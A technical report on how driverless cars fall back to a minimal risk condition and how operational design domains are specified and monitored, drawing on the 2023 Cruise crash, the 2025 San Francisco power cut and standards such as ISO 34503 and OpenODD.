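| A brake caliper, so that the car pulls to the left | Steering correction and a "limp-home" mode, which can limit speed and manoeuvres | Minimal risk condition |
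| Main and backup power, or all computing | At most a separate stopping function in the vehicle | A bare stop in its path |

The backup can be simpler than the main system, because it only has to get the car to a stopping place, but it must not fail for the same reason as the main system. A second computer on the same power supply is useless when that supply fails, and two computers running identical software will make the same mistake. SAE allows the car to leave its domain temporarily during the fallback, so a car whose domain excludes heavy rain could drive through a downpour to reach a lay-by.

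SAE does not count the stop in the last row as a minimal risk condition, because the driving system is no longer working. A driver behind might not notice the difference, since a minimal risk condition can also be a stop in the lane. But a working system can compare the risks of driving on, pulling off the road and stopping in place, while after a total failure the car stops wherever it happens to be.

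### Whether a stopped car is a safe car

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify.

A car stopped in a lane can cause a rear-end crash or block an ambulance. In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating hard braking and immobilised cars at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, and noted that both can increase the risk of a crash. Pulling over is also risky because the car has to move, possibly after a collision that its software has misread. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco moved when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025 Waymo cars in the same city stood at junctions that they should have cleared.

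### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would clear its path in time, and the car sped up by about 8 mph while she crossed its lane. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan.

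| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0.25 s before | The car sends steering and braking commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops with her underneath |
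| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s after | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The car moved off to pull over because its software had recorded a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software was designed to select a response to each collision based on the road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Often it pulled the car out of traffic, and sometimes it kept the car where it was.

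The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so spare hardware would not have helped. The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on a wrong description of the crash. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the collision. The degraded mode probably limited the harm, since without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

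Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging either, because the car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that the car's data suggested it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, and that it should have needed an override from remote staff before moving. Under that rule, some cars would block traffic after a collision until remote staff responded. That seems acceptable, because collisions with pedestrians are rare and moving the car can make the injuries much worse.

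All 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software had the fault. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet might never have such a collision, but a fleet that had driven 200 million miles, as Waymo's has, would have between two and twenty on average. Cruise updated the software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary.

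### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

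The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But between noon and 11 pm the company logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area, which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, about two per car on average, because only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

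Even so, SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

An example with invented numbers shows how a fleet that runs well for a few hours could end in gridlock. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote assistants, who each take a minute per request and so can answer 600 requests an hour in total. If each car asks for help once every two hours, 400 requests arrive per hour and delays are short. If each moving car asks twice as often, once an hour, the queue grows until about 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are standing still for about 20 minutes each. The 600 cars still moving then send only as many requests as the assistants can answer. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders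 cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

Smith suspects that poor queue management can make such delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car might have had no effect until another moved. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is fair, although the rule that made the cars wait was also a design decision. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

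Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. Fewer requests shorten the queue but also reduce human checks at dangerous junctions. The 7,000 crossings would be better evidence for this change if Waymo reported how many of them the cars made without asking.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

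If 1,000 cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per hour of stopping, for unrelated reasons, about one car stops each hour, which a small recovery crew can handle. Five or more would stop in the same hour about once every eleven days, and ten or more about once in a thousand years.

If the fleet runs day and night, it already has about 8,760 stops a year. A shared fault that stops all 1,000 cars at once, once a year, would raise the total to 9,760 and the average from 1 stop per hour to 1.11. An annual report would show a modest deterioration, even though 1,000 cars had blocked the city's streets for one evening.

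Cruise's fault was in every car, but only a rare kind of collision could trigger it, so it would have affected one car at a time. The power cut triggered the same cautious behaviour in many cars on the same evening. Neither problem came from a broken part, so a spare computer is not designed to fix either. The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026 shows that the problem is not limited to San Francisco.

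An operator can also take its cars off the road in advance. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before further storms in November 2026, a week after its cars had backed up traffic during flooding. This is in effect a fallback for the whole fleet, but it works only for events that can be forecast. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Earthquakes are a harder case, and Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one.

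### When remote help changes the level

Driverless cars still depend on people. A dispatcher checks that a car is ready for the road and engages the system. After that, remote staff may advise the car or drive it. In one SAE example of remote assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

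Remote driving lowers the level only if the system relies on it for the fallback. A Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks itself remains Level 4 when a remote driver brings it back to the yard, because it performed its own fallback first. The 2021 edition of J3016 also allows Level 3 vehicles with nobody inside, if the remote person acting as the fallback can respond to evident vehicle faults as well as to alerts. This condition is hard to meet because a remote person cannot feel faults such as a burst tyre.

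Smith would also consider how a car waits for advice. He would class it as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if it just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. Waymo could reply that SAE accepts a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition, and that Waymo's assistants give advice and do not drive. That is a good defence under the current text, but it would cover almost any stop, however badly placed, which is a strong reason to add the floor that Smith wants.

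Developers also have to choose which kind of remote help to build. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that companies should start from the domain but tend to pick whatever is easier to integrate. Their example is a Level 4 lorry that drives between depots, mostly on motorways, and they describe its domain using the six layers of the PEGASUS method.

| Layer of the domain | Better form of remote help | Reason |
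|---|---|---|
| Roads | Driving | A person can drive for miles without lane markings |
| Signs, signals and roadside stations | Driving at complex junctions, assistance at toll and weigh stations | Dealing with station staff needs no steering |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Driving | Assistance can begin only after the lorry has stopped |
| Moving objects | Usually neither | There is too little time for a handover |
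| Weather and light | Driving in poor visibility, assistance for rerouting | People interpret hidden markings better, but rerouting is planning |
| Network coverage | Assistance | It tolerates delays and dropped connections |

The comparison is based on reasoning about a single use case, without measurements, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Much of the advantage they see in remote driving comes from taking over while the lorry is moving, but they leave the safety of that manoeuvre to future research. Taking over on the move would bring back the Level 3 handover problem, with a video delay added. The lorry would also count as Level 3 if it could not stop safely when no remote driver answered.

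Remote help depends on a network that could fail in a disaster. Smith notes that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help. Remote driving would have failed for the same reason.

### Who answers for the car

Under J3016, the tasks of fleet operations include acting as the "responsible agent" towards the police, emergency services and other authorities. The standard leaves legal liability to legislators, who have taken different approaches. The American model law makes a company the legal driver. Germany has created the role of Technical Supervisor, who, according to Hans and Walter, ensures compliance with traffic law without constantly monitoring the driving. Japan's Level 4 permits involve an operation supervisor.

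A responsible company also has to be reachable. During the power cut, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City officials and Waymo later agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to remove the cars.

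Staff also have to share information within the company. The remote contractors in Arizona seem to have known almost immediately that the Cruise car had dragged the woman, but the crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention the dragging aloud, according to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that staff intended to mislead regulators. Regulators suspended the company's driverless operations, and Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

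### Measuring the fallback

The time from the start of a fault to a stop out of traffic, and the share of cars that never make such a stop, are better measures of the fallback than crash rates, because the fallback runs rarely and much of the harm falls on people stuck behind the car. Operators should report the slowest cases as well as the average, with separate figures for broken parts, domain exits and waits for advice.

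Measuring blocked lanes requires recording how long each stop lasts. California counts a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop the same way. The 1,593 stops during the power cut total at least 53 hours, but the true figure could be several times that, and the count does not show how many of those hours blocked a lane. Waymo first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It released the number three weeks later but still claims confidentiality for such data in its quarterly reports.

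For remote staff, the useful figures are the highest number of requests per hour, the number the team can answer, and the longest wait. A regulator could also ask for the largest number of cars that stopped within the same hour in one district, which would expose a shared fault that the annual average hides. To collect data before the next disaster, an operator could cut the remote link to a few dozen cars on a test site, switch off the traffic lights, and count how many cars get out of the road by themselves.

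## How an operational design domain is written down

A driverless car can stop safely at the edge of its domain only if somebody has defined that edge in terms that a sensor or an inspector can check. "Good weather on city streets" is too vague because it leaves open how much rain still counts as good weather. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, a talk from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), summarises an early domain of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as motorways in heavy traffic, with at least two lanes, no tunnels, speeds up to 60 km/h and visible lane markings. Anyone can check the number of lanes and the speed, but "heavy" traffic and "visible" markings need a definition first.

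### A shared list of attributes

The British standards body BSI supplied such definitions in PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). Its contents fed into an international standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). BSI has since removed the material that ISO 34503 replaced and turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard, as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains.

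Both documents sort conditions into three branches. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. The table lists some of the attributes with their measures from BSI's 2020 text.

| Branch | Attribute | Measure |
|---|---|---|
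| Scenery | Road type | Motorway, A-road, B-road, minor road, shared space and others, with speed limits |
| Scenery | Road surface | Material, damage, and conditions such as ice or standing water |
| Environment | Wind | m/s, as an average over 2 to 10 minutes and as a 3-second gust |
| Environment | Rain | mm/h: light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, then cloudburst |
| Environment | Snowfall | Visibility: light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
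| Environment | Light | Lux: day above 2,000, night below 1 |
| Dynamic | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate and types of road user |
| Dynamic | The vehicle | Speed |

The rain bands are suggestions, and a maker may choose others. Some measures suit people better than machines. BSI points out that visibility relates to human eyesight, so it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light. For a car that relies on lidar, a 500 m visibility limit is at best an indirect measure of what the sensor can detect.

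The attributes form a tree, and a maker who names a branch accepts everything beneath it. Writing only "rain" includes a cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h, so ISO tells makers of a system that can handle only light rain to write the limit of 2.5 mm/h into the domain. Likewise, a domain that names a zone includes everything inside it that the maker doesn't explicitly exclude, so a maker who specifies only a geofence commits to far more than it seems.

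### Including, excluding and combining

The writer of a domain can start with nothing allowed and add conditions, or start with everything allowed and remove them. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, call the first kind restrictive and the second permissive. Both can describe the same set of conditions, but an omission has opposite effects. If the writer forgets tunnels, a restrictive domain excludes them and a permissive one includes them. For a car without a driver, forgetting a condition is safer in a restrictive domain.

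Some limits depend on each other. In ISO's example, a system may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only at 40 km/h in rain. BSI allows a domain to be written as either a checklist or a set of sentences, but warns that a checklist may miss such dependencies because it has one row per attribute. Sentences can capture them, for instance with a final exception that rules out motorways when it rains.

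Writing the same domain twice in ordinary language also produces mistakes, and BSI's own examples contain some. One describes the domain of Capri, a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, in a checklist and again in sentences. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the sentences permit both at any depth. The sentences also set limits on wind (15 m/s) and rain (10 mm/h) that the checklist lacks. In another example, the text allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is 2 mm. The drafters presumably meant curves with a radius of at least 500 m. A human reader corrects this without noticing, but software would apply it literally and reject every bend on a real road.

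### What the system is for, what the site presents, what is happening now

ISO separates three sets of conditions that people often confuse. The operational design domain is the set of conditions specified for the system. The target operational domain covers all the conditions that occur over a year in the place where somebody wants to use the system. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

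Before buying a vehicle, operators compare the conditions in which they want to run it with its design domain. Suppose a town wants a shuttle from 7 am to 7 pm, but the shuttle is designed for daylight only. If December daylight lasts from about 8 am to 4 pm, the service loses four of its twelve hours that month, and the council can decide whether it still wants the shuttle. Throughout each trip, the system must also compare current conditions with the design domain, which depends on sensing as much as on how the domain is defined.

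ISO is unclear about how the design and target domains relate. It first expects the target domain to be larger, then expects the design domain to be larger, and finally allows for both. The confusion probably comes from mixing a description of what usually happens with a requirement. A town will present some conditions that the system cannot handle, which makes the target domain larger, but a buyer would like the system to handle them all, which would require a design domain at least as large. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticizes earlier definitions for using ambiguous terms. He argues that these definitions had no plain term for the operating conditions themselves, so people invented many others and made matters more complicated.

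### A town shuttle, tested three times

The shuttle's maker could write its domain as a short restrictive list:

- Anything not listed is outside.
- Streets: minor roads inside a mapped boundary.
- Surface: asphalt, dry or wet, without ice, snow or standing water.
- Shuttle's speed: up to 30 km/h.
- Light: at least 2,000 lx.
- Rain: below 2.5 mm/h.

The limit on light uses BSI's figure for daytime. This works better than clock hours because it also excludes times when a storm makes it dark at noon. The shuttle's sensors only have to supply a value for each line, and the table gives these values for three invented moments on the same street.

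| | Tuesday, 11 am | Tuesday, 6 pm, December | Wednesday, noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Dry asphalt | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt |
| Speed | 28 km/h | 22 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Light | 15,000 lx | 20 lx, from street lamps | 6,000 lx |
| Rain | None | None | 20 seconds at 9 mm/h, dry before and after |
| Result | Inside | Outside, because of the light | Unclear |

The third moment is unclear because the list does not give an averaging period for rain. The shower averages 3 mm/h over one minute, which is outside the domain, but 0.3 mm/h over ten minutes, which is well inside it. For this reason, BSI requires anyone who sets a rain limit to state the interval and area of the measurement. Rain can vary within seconds and within tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle may be much higher than the average at a gauge.

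The maker could therefore write "below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute by a gauge on the shuttle's roof". The 20-second shower would then be outside the domain, and the shuttle would have to slow down or stop for it. ISO also lets makers add a time allowance, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, which would keep the shuttle going. Both versions are precise, but choosing between them requires testing what the shuttle's cameras can see in rain of 9 mm/h, and no taxonomy can replace that test. In its scope notice for the new guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, BSI promised detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

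### Domains that a computer can read

A simulator that generates test scenarios needs the domain in a format that software can read. The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), which maintains file formats for the car industry, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD defines a common structure for domains, with separate rules for inclusion and exclusion. Users can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in ASAM's scenario language or in YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), and convert between these formats. The structure also covers the target and current domains, so software can compare all of them. The University of Warwick led the early work on the concept. Its *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* describes the aim as letting manufacturers and authorities find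 out whether a vehicle may drive in an authority's area.

Once a domain is a file, a program can check it for errors. Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, Apple's configuration language. A template fixes which attributes exist and which values each may take. In their demonstration, a lane's speed limit must lie between 0 and 30. When they enter 31, the program does not produce the domain and reports the line responsible. The direction of travel has no preset value, so a writer who forgets to choose left or right also gets an error. A template requiring a curve radius of at least 10 m would have caught BSI's 2 mm bend.

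The checks are only as good as the template. Skoglund and colleagues show one that accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m, so it would reject another of BSI's examples, which requires lanes at least 3.7 m wide. Preset values are a less obvious risk. In the demonstration the writer sets only four values, and the template fills in the rest, including the entry that lane markings are clear. Skoglund and colleagues count this as an advantage because writers can concentrate on what matters to them. But the domain can then state that lane markings are clear even if its writer never thought about them. Skoglund and colleagues also acknowledge that their templates do not refer back to the clauses of the ISO text, so somebody has to check by hand that each entry still means what ISO meant.

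A different kind of program checks the logic. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, translate a YAML domain into formulas for a solver, which is software that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of conditions. It answers two questions:

1. Can any situation at all satisfy the domain? If a colleague restricts the shuttle to streets with a limit of 50 km/h or more and somebody else restricts it to streets with a limit of 30 km/h or less, the domain is empty, and the solver finds the contradiction.
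2. Does a particular situation satisfy it? Their example is a parking assistant that needs a curved space more than 12 m long. The domain excludes spaces that are on the hard shoulder, or partly in the lane, and also have a puddle or snow. A space of 13 m, on a curve, snow-covered and on the shoulder, is outside.

Rafie and colleagues ran the second check on up to 5,000 situations, against domains with 6 and with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also tried the tool on confidential material from a carmaker.

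In the parking example, the exclusion applies only when the surface and the location are both bad, so a snow-covered space in an ordinary location stays inside the domain. The engineers may have wanted that. If they meant either condition to be enough to exclude a space, they used "and" where they needed "or", and a solver cannot detect that mistake.

The solver looks for a set of values that fits, so it can pick any value for an attribute that the situation leaves out. If the shuttle's light sensor failed on that December evening, a script like the published one would let the solver fill in bright daylight and report that the shuttle was inside its domain. A safer script would check whether any possible value of the missing attribute would put the shuttle outside its domain and, if so, treat the shuttle as having left it.

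The languages used to write these descriptions also change. If a later version of a language moved the start of "heavy rain" from 7.6 to 10 mm/h, every old file that excluded heavy rain would no longer exclude rain between those two rates. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) recommends tying each description to one version of the language, with a migration step that shows the user any change in meaning.

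### The attribute that nobody listed

Koopman has long argued that a geofence specifies very little of an operational design domain. Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 paper, *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, examined the factors that NHTSA listed in 2017: road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". They found from their own projects that the "other" category was long and hard to complete without experience. Their additions include air density, blue stop signs, temporary traffic rules for hurricane evacuations and the customary signals that road users give each other. BSI's taxonomy, published in 2020, has no heading for customary signals.

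The domain is one of four lists that they think engineers have to check together. The others are the objects and events the car may meet, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may develop. The maker must either declare each combination of entries outside the intended operation or make sure the system handles it. Calling a combination unlikely is not enough, because in a large fleet unlikely things often happen to some vehicle.

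The number of combinations grows very fast. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per simulated run, one computer would need about two years to try them all, and a thousand computers would need less than a day. If the other three lists had only ten entries each, the total would be a thousand times larger, and the thousand computers would also need about two years. Engineers can instead test every pair of values. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen runs cover them all. This method can miss problems that need three conditions at once, and Koopman and Fratrik warn specifically about combinations that are dangerous although each part is harmless.

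More computers would solve much of this problem, but they cannot test an attribute that is not on the list. On a clear January morning, low sun at the end of the shuttle's street may shine straight into its cameras. The shuttle's list sets a minimum for light but no maximum, so conditions meet every listed limit and the system keeps driving when it can hardly see. Under the list's first line, anything not listed is outside the domain, but the software cannot apply that rule to the glare because it has no entry in which to record it. BSI's taxonomy includes the height and position of the sun, so a maker who worked through it would probably have found this gap. Koopman and Fratrik describe their own much longer list as "almost certainly incomplete".

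ISO acknowledges that no practical domain definition will cover everything that can occur at a site. It asks makers to draw the boundary objectively and to build in a fallback for when the car crosses it. This is a sound approach for conditions that the maker listed and excluded, but a weak one for low sun, because the fallback starts only when the system detects that the car has left the domain.

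### Choosing attributes by risk

Another reply is that a domain can be incomplete if what it leaves out is not too dangerous. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual practice as cutting off the long tail of improbable situations at the point where the remaining risk is low enough. The risks of different conditions can be compared by multiplying how often each occurs by how often it leads to a serious crash.

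Ranking conditions by this product can give a different order from ranking them by frequency. Suppose a fleet meets hail once every 100,000 miles and has a serious crash in one hailstorm out of 1,000. Hail then causes one serious crash per 100 million miles. If the fleet meets a street parade only once every million miles but has a serious crash at one parade out of ten, parades cause one serious crash per 10 million miles. Parades are rarer than hail but cause ten times as many serious crashes, so a maker with time to add only one attribute should add parades.

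This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, because nobody can estimate the risk of the others. Skoglund and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Lee and colleagues that partly avoids this problem by mapping regions where the assessed risk is acceptable. If the shuttle keeps braking hard on one street, an operator can exclude the street without knowing the cause. The approach should work well for hidden causes that stay in one place, such as a badly placed mirror, and less well for those that come and go, such as the sun.

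### Deriving the domain from recordings

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order. Experts normally write the domain early in development, before much data exists. This team, also at DLR, computes it afterwards from recorded situations. Each recording is a point whose coordinates are the values of its attributes, such as speed or altitude. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped curve with a height of 1 at the point, falling towards 0 with distance. A new situation *x* gets a score between 0 and 1 from each curve, and the scores combine as follows:

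α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two nearby recordings give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold.

The method sets the width of the curves from the typical gap between neighbouring recordings. It makes them narrower around isolated recordings, so that a single odd one does not cause a large region to be counted as inside the domain. Engineers hold back some recordings and choose a threshold that would wrongly exclude no more than a set share of them, such as 10%. If they also have examples of situations that are definitely outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby curves until all of those examples score very low.

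Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they could compare its results with the known true domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for a system that advises pilots on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for one that advises on horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the situations inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The 10% rate applies only to situations like the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain.

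The method also did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. When the team cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, the hull still included 55% of the test points in the gap. The method's curves included 4%, and about 0.5% once the method had examples from the gap.

For a shuttle, errors of this kind would mostly be on the safe side, with a domain smaller than the system could manage. Nobody has shown this for driving, where many attributes are categories such as road type, while the method works with continuous numbers. The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues state, is that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the shuttle had often driven into low sun and avoided accidents only by luck, the method would include low sun in the domain. It can also miss a relevant attribute, because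 it uses only those that somebody chose to record.

A derived domain also reflects the operator's commercial decisions, which J3016 allows. If the shuttle never runs on Sundays because few people would ride it, the recordings include no Sunday trips, and the computed domain excludes Sundays. The reason for a limit can be just as unclear in a hand-written domain, where "no service after 7 pm" could mean that the cameras fail at dusk or that the evening buses are cheaper. A maker could make this clear by marking each limit as technical or commercial and giving the test result behind each technical one.

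### When a specification is good enough

Precision is fairly easy to test. A regulator could take 1,000 moments from a vehicle's logs, many of them near the boundary, and ask two teams that did not write the domain to classify each one as inside or outside. The teams would disagree about the shower at noon, and each disagreement would identify a line that needs a unit, an interval or a place of measurement. This test would be especially useful to authorities that attach conditions to a permit, as Japan's do for Level 4 services, because it could reveal conditions that an operator and an inspector read differently before the difference causes a problem. ISO adds that testing should cover the inside of the domain, the crossing of its boundary and the outside, including attempts to switch the system on where it should not activate.

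It is harder to check whether the list of attributes is complete, but an operator can estimate this from its own records. It can collect every hard braking, unplanned stop and human intervention that happened while all the listed attributes were within limits, and sort these events by cause. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives the chance that the next event will have a new cause. This is roughly the number of causes that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. With 400 events and 20 causes that occurred once, the chance is about 5%. If this chance falls as the miles add up, the list is covering more of the conditions that matter at the site, and an operator could reasonably keep the safety driver until the figure is low. The estimate holds only for conditions like those in the log, so one based on 400 events collected between May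 and September would not cover ice.

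## How a vehicle detects that it is leaving its domain

Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor and enforce the limits of their domain, but the manufacturer chooses the method. A car can easily check some limits, such as its speed, but detecting that its cameras are missing things is much harder.

### When a short change counts as an exit

In SAE's lane-line example, the system keeps driving when the lines fade briefly and asks the user to take over when they fade for longer, although the stated condition is the same in both cases. The difference is whether the system can keep the car in its lane until the lines return.

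Suppose a car has 0.8 m of room on each side within its lane and drifts sideways by 0.1 m per second when it cannot detect the lane lines. It leaves its lane after eight seconds, so a Level 3 system that gives ten seconds' notice would be too late even if it alerted the user as soon as the lines vanished. If the digital map and the vehicle ahead help the system reduce the drift to 0.02 m per second, the car has 40 seconds, and the system can wait 30 seconds before asking the user to take over. Waiting is usually better than an immediate handover because most gaps in the lines are short and every handover carries some risk.

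The manufacturer sets the waiting time when it designs the system, and the software applies it on the road. If the manufacturer leaves the time allowances that ISO permits out of the published domain, its cars may regularly drive through conditions that the domain excludes, and a regulator cannot tell whether this is a fault or intended.

### Position, speed and weather

Position and speed are the easiest limits to monitor. The car compares its location with the geofence and its speed with the permitted maximum. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify monitors that follow fixed rules like these. The checks are weakest when the map is out of date.

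A vehicle needs sensors to detect rain, fog and light, and somebody has to choose the limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, derived such limits from hazards, using an automated valet parking system as their example. They started with a failure, such as not detecting a pedestrian, and used a fault tree (a diagram of the events that can lead to a failure) to trace its causes back to conditions that a sensor can measure, including rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. They then divided each condition into numerical bands, much as BSI's taxonomy does.

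An algorithm then refined the limits using simulated runs. Engineers need to check rules produced this way before a car uses them, because two of the published rules contradict each other. Under the same light, fog and sun conditions, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while the other puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it when there is little rain. The first rule probably lacks an upper limit.

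### Recognising conditions with a camera

No simple sensor detects a worn lane marking or a sign hidden by branches. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take images and text together, could recognize such conditions without extra training for the task. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions, and measured how often a model named the condition shown.

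The instructions made a large difference. Given one long list of conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right one in 40% of the photographs. Dividing the list among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, raised this to 59%, and telling each expert what visual evidence to look for raised it to 73%. Asking the model to recheck its answers lowered the score to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first lowered the score to 22%, because early mistakes carried over into later steps. With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, and two open models scored 67% and 45%.

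Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on, though good enough for work such as checking a route in advance, where people can catch mistakes. The photographs were probably easier than real driving, since the researchers chose clear examples, mostly in daylight. However, a car sees each condition in many frames. If misses were independent, a model that misses 27% of conditions in one frame would miss only 2% in all of three frames. But a model that cannot recognize a particular road marking will miss it in every frame. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

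The 232-condition test measured only misses. A second test, on street images with simpler, more common objects, also measured false detections. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 18% of its detections were wrong.

### Estimating the quality of perception

A car can be within every listed limit and still detect its surroundings poorly, like the shuttle facing low sun. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a pedestrian on a crossing. Engineers would like to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect her, but the car cannot measure this directly because it has no record of the people it failed to detect.

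Engineers therefore use indirect measures. They can run several neural networks on the same image, or run one network several times with random parts switched off, and treat disagreement between the results as a sign of uncertainty. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes and can all miss the same pedestrian. Engineers can also use the time of day, the weather and the car's speed, which affect how well perception works.

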